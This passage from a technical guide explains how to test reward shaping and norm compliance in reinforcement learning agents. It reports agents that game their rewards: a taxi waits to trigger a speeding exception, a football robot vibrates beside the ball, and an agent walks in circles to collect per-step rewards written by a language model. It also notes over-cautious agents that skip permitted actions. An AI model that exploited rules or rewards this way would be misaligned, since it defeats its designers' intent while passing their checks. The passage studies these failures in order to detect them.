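Comparing all the values is safer than comparing only the best actions. Suppose the programmer gives the goal a potential of 1 instead of 0. The path's value rises by 0.66 to 7.95, and the lawn's rises by 0.81 to 7.81. The path is still best, so the policies match, but the unequal increases reveal the error because a correct potential shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

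If the values match and the path is best, compliance is optimal in the model and the potential has not changed that. The training program may still differ from the model, for example because it rescales rewards. To check for this, the designer can log the discounted sum of the shaping rewards in each episode. The sum should be −Φ(s₀) in every episode that reaches a true ending. For the robot, this is 0 on both routes.

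### Count violations separately from reward

The robot's return is 7.29 if it takes the path and 7.00 if it crosses the lawn and pays the penalty. On a graph of average reward, that 4% difference could be mistaken for a slightly slow delivery, so the designer needs to count violations separately.

Alcaraz plots norm violations and average reward separately for a simulated taxi. In one version of the task, both fell early in training. The taxi had learned not to pick up a passenger where stopping was illegal, but it had not yet found the passenger it could collect from a parking space. Reward rose again once it did. A designer who saw only the reward might have concluded that training was going wrong.

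The designer should also count how often the agent uses its permissions, because counting only violations can make an over-cautious agent look better. In one of the Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues, the agent could eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Agents trained with PPO ate only 0.02 forbidden ghosts per game, but they also ate just 0.73 permitted ones, compared with 1.82 for agents without norms. DQN agents ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts and 1.90 permitted ones. The PPO agents probably ate fewer permitted ghosts because they had more trouble telling the ghosts apart.

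When norms conflict, some violations are unavoidable, and the designer should count the avoidable ones separately. When PPO agents were both forbidden to eat ghosts and required to eat one before a deadline, they ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games, they ate a ghost and also missed the deadline.

Exploration causes some violations during training, and these disappear when the designer sets ε to 0. If an agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, the test results also depend on whether the agent samples its actions from those probabilities or always takes the most probable one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested agents trained without shaping on the lava task. With sampling, the agents died in 1.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%. When they always took the most probable action, they never died but ran out of time in 38%. The designer should test the agent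 in the mode people will use.

A record without violations also needs to cover enough trials. If a robot has no violations in 300 independent trials, the designer can rule out a violation rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies for each setting and tested each policy on 10,000 games. They also retested the penalties that had done best in their search, because the best result is partly due to luck.

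Reporting each trained policy's violation rate as well as the average helps distinguish problems that would need different remedies. The average is 5% if one robot in twenty always crosses the lawn and the others never do, but also if every robot crosses on one trip in twenty.

None of these counts shows why an agent complies, because a potential can keep the robot on the path early in training even without a penalty.

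### Remove the potential

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used shaping only during training and scored the trained agents on the task reward alone. If the potential is defined on states, removing it from a trained agent changes the score but not the behaviour, because the agent chooses actions by its learned values. With look-ahead advice, the program must store Q̂ + Φ in an ordinary table before removing the potential.

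A robot that complies only because of a permanent action bias fails this test.

An agent that passes the simple test doesn't need the potential to choose its actions, but it may comply only because it hasn't finished learning. The designer can check this by continuing to train it on the base reward alone. For example, a robot without a penalty will probably still keep to the path after fifty starts and pass the test, but after about sixty more it will switch to the lawn. A robot with the penalty of 2 stays on the path.

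Before this further training, the designer has to convert the estimates to a potential of 0, as when replacing one potential with another. Otherwise the estimate for leaving the lawn still includes the refund from the old potential. The robot without a penalty would then stop complying after a single crossing, and the designer would underestimate how long temporary compliance lasts.

### Reverse or randomise the potential

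When the potential favours the norm, a bug that also favours it can go unnoticed. Suppose the program omits the shaping reward on the last step, which accidentally adds a penalty of 4.5 for crossing the lawn. The penalty outweighs the 2.5 that the lawn is worth, so the robot takes the path and seems to have learned the norm.

If the designer reverses the sign, the lawn has a potential of 5. With the same bug, the robot gains 4.5 on entering the lawn and never loses it later. The lawn is then worth 11.50, and the robot crosses it no matter how long it trains. In a correct program, the lawn is worth 7.00 with either potential, and the robot ends up on the path. Random potentials can reveal other mistakes of this kind, provided that terminal states keep a potential of 0.

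The robot may take much longer to learn with the reversed potential. If it crosses the lawn first, it usually keeps crossing until its estimate for the path passes 7.00. That takes 14 trips along the path, or about 280 starts if the robot takes the path on one start in twenty. A designer who stopped after 200 starts would wrongly conclude that the program had a bug.

Hounwanou and colleagues warn that a bad potential can steer the agent away from the useful parts of its environment. If the agent fails to reach the optimum in a limited time, the result is therefore inconclusive, and the designer should go back to the exact solution. Success is more informative, but it won't reveal a bug too small to change the best action.

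A useful control is to leave out the deduction −Φ(s) on purpose. If the robot still passes, the test is not sensitive enough to detect that mistake.

### Raise the gain from violating

If the penalty is what keeps the robot off the grass, a large enough delivery reward should outweigh it. For a delivery reward of R, the path is worth 0.729R and the lawn 0.9R − 2. The two are equal when R = 2 / 0.171 = 11.70, so a fully trained robot should take the path when the reward is 11 and cross the lawn when it is 12. The designer can also keep the reward at 10 and lower the penalty. The robot should then cross the lawn once the penalty falls below 1.71.

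The table shows the results that four programs should give when tested with the exact solution, the reversed potential and the rising reward. In each pair, the first value is for the path and the second is for the lawn, both at the start and with a delivery reward of 10. The reversed-potential test reverses every potential in the program, including the mistaken one on the goal.

| Program | Values with the potential | Values with it reversed | Reward at which compliance fails |
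|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.29, 7.00 | 7.29, 7.00 | 11.70 |
| Last shaping reward missing | 7.29, 2.50 | 7.29, 11.50 | 38.01 |
| Goal has a potential of 5 | 10.57, 11.05 | 4.01, 2.95 | 7.20 |
| No penalty | 7.29, 9.00 | 7.29, 9.00 | Any reward above 0 |

Compliance well beyond the calculated threshold is a warning sign. Either something other than the penalty is discouraging the violation, or the robot has not learned how much reward the violation brings. Near the threshold, the two routes are almost equally good, so learning is slow and the designer should test rewards both above and below the threshold.

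As Neufeld and colleagues raised the penalty for eating ghosts in Pac-Man, violations and the average score both fell, then levelled off. The start of the plateau is roughly the observed threshold. The penalty their search selected, 1,637, need not be close to that threshold, since any penalty on the plateau gives similar compliance.

They also ran the search on the small merchant task, where Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 algorithm can calculate the smallest sufficient punishments. The search found different punishments but the same policy. A designer who wants to check a calculation therefore has to search for the smallest punishment that works, rather than any that works.

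### Agents that satisfy the rule and defeat its purpose

An agent can pass all these tests and still exploit an exception. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that follow a norm's formal rules but use loopholes to get around its purpose. Alcaraz's thesis compares this with people who reportedly adopted dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns so they could go outside.

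In one of the thesis's examples, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man has an incentive to approach orange ghosts and then eat them under this exception.

The simulated taxi did something similar in practice. An exception allowed it to drive fast only in the evening, and waiting carried no penalty before it had a passenger, so it learned to wait for the evening before collecting one. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations, so neither of Alcaraz's two graphs showed anything wrong.

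The way the program counts violations explains this. Alcaraz uses two signals for each norm. C is −1 if a move goes against the norm and 0 otherwise, and D is −1 if an exception has suspended the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

V = min(0, C − D)

If the robot crosses the lawn while the ban is in force, V = −1. If an exception applies, C and D cancel and V = 0, whether the exception arose by chance or the robot arranged it. A designer who logs C as well as V can see how often the robot relies on exceptions and then check what triggered them.

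Alcaraz's definition covers moves that go against a suspended norm without a good excuse. One excuse is that something outside the agent suspended the norm and the agent had no compliant route to its goal. The other is that the agent itself suspended the norm while following a compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force. As printed, the definition requires both excuses. In the test cases, either one is enough, which makes more sense because usually only one thing causes the norm to be suspended.

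An agent counts as responsible for suspending a norm if it could have chosen an action that made the suspension less likely. To judge this, the agent learns a separate Q-value for suspension, which records the worst signal along a route rather than the sum. With a sum, a longer route would make the agent seem more responsible, because D stays at −1 on every step after the norm is suspended.

### Three methods and six test cases

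Alcaraz proposes three methods, all of which rank several Q-values and use each one only to break ties in those before it:

- Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself suspended, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C has the same first two priorities. It then maximises the number of goals reached, minimises all remaining non-compliance and finally maximises reward.
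- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses non-compliance if the agent suspended the norm while pursuing a goal by a route that minimised violations and on which it expected to comply.

The test cases vary who suspends the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that leads it to suspend the norm. Two of the eight combinations make no sense, which leaves six:

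| Case | Correct behaviour | Methods that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All three |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An agent can buy and store grid energy only if it takes less than it needs from a shared pool | Take what it needs and buy nothing | All three |
| The same, but the agent leaves energy in the pool for its neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
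| A tram may speed only when late, and can make itself late by waiting for extra passengers | Leave on time | All three |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is a goal in itself | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | All three |

An agent that only maximises reward behaves correctly in one of the six cases, the blocked road without a detour. Lex behaves correctly in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The difference between Lex-C and Lex-O depends on a debatable judgement. Lex-C lets the agent share its energy but not profit from the exception afterwards, and Alcaraz suggests using Lex-C if you think this is right.

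These results show that the methods implement the definition, but they don't establish that the methods would work on a real tram. Each case is a deterministic environment with a handful of states, designed around the same distinctions as the methods. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the agent's goals. In a random environment, strict ranking would again make an agent avoid tiny risks no matter what it had to give up, so Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin. None of the methods handles two agents that suspend each other's norms.

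The test of responsibility also distinguishes a delivery robot that waits on purpose to trigger an exception to the lawn rule from one that someone else has delayed, which a penalty could not do. Under Lex, only the robot that chose to wait is responsible for the exception.

### Why shaping neither causes nor cures norm avoidance

In the example of the robot that waits for an exception, the penalty of 2 does not apply when the exception does. Taking the path is therefore worth 7.29, crossing at once 7.00, and waiting and then crossing 8.10. An exact potential on states lowers all three values by the same amount, so waiting stays 0.81 ahead of the path whatever score the designer gives to the lawn or the delay. If the potential is on actions, the robot adds it back when choosing, so the result is the same.

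For the same reason, an exact potential cannot make waiting optimal if it is not already optimal under the base reward. Suppose the penalty applies to every crossing, including those under the exception. Waiting and then crossing is worth 0.9 × 7.00 = 6.30, so the robot takes the path. If the designer adds a plain bonus of 2 for crossing under the exception, perhaps to teach the robot that such crossings are allowed, waiting is worth 8.10 again and the robot has an incentive to create the exception. With a potential, later shaping terms would cancel the bonus.

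*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists other cases of agents exploiting added rewards that changed the optimal policy. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

A potential can still delay the agent's discovery that avoiding the norm earns more reward, so the avoidance may not appear for a while. The exact solution is the best place to look for norm avoidance, as long as the model includes the norm's exceptions and everything that can trigger them. For the robot, the model has to include the time and the option of waiting.

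### Diagnosing rewards written by a language model

A language model can write a reward function as code, but the code may reward the wrong thing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a debugging problem and identifies two common faults. The first is "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time. The second is code that misrepresents the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to have any effect.

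The method trains an agent for 500 episodes with the generated reward, then applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the agent may be collecting added reward without doing the task. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the added reward may be too weak. The program sends the code, the results and any warnings back to the language model, which revises the reward function up to three times before full training.

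On a task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, its success rate was 2.3% without added rewards, 58.3% with the model's first version of those rewards and 97.6% with the revised version. On a harder task, the rates were 11.7%, 31.2% and 86.7%.

The warnings were probably not the main cause of this improvement. When the model received a general list of common faults and the numerical results, without specific warnings, success rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues also compared revised functions with first attempts written from equally detailed instructions, using three language models on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

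The rules also gave false alarms. In simulated running tasks with no definition of success, the recorded success rate was always 0 and the average reward was about 2,000. The program therefore warned of exploitation every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

These generated rewards are not differences of potentials, so they may not preserve the optimal policy. A designer could instead have the model generate a potential and calculate the shaping reward from it with ordinary code. Flooding could then slow learning but not change the optimum, and the designer could check the discounted sum of the shaping rewards in each episode instead of relying on a threshold. The model could still misidentify which cells are lawn.

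To detect norm violations, the warning rules also need a measure of compliance. A robot that delivers every parcel by crossing the lawn has a success rate of 100%, so a rule triggered by low success would never flag it.
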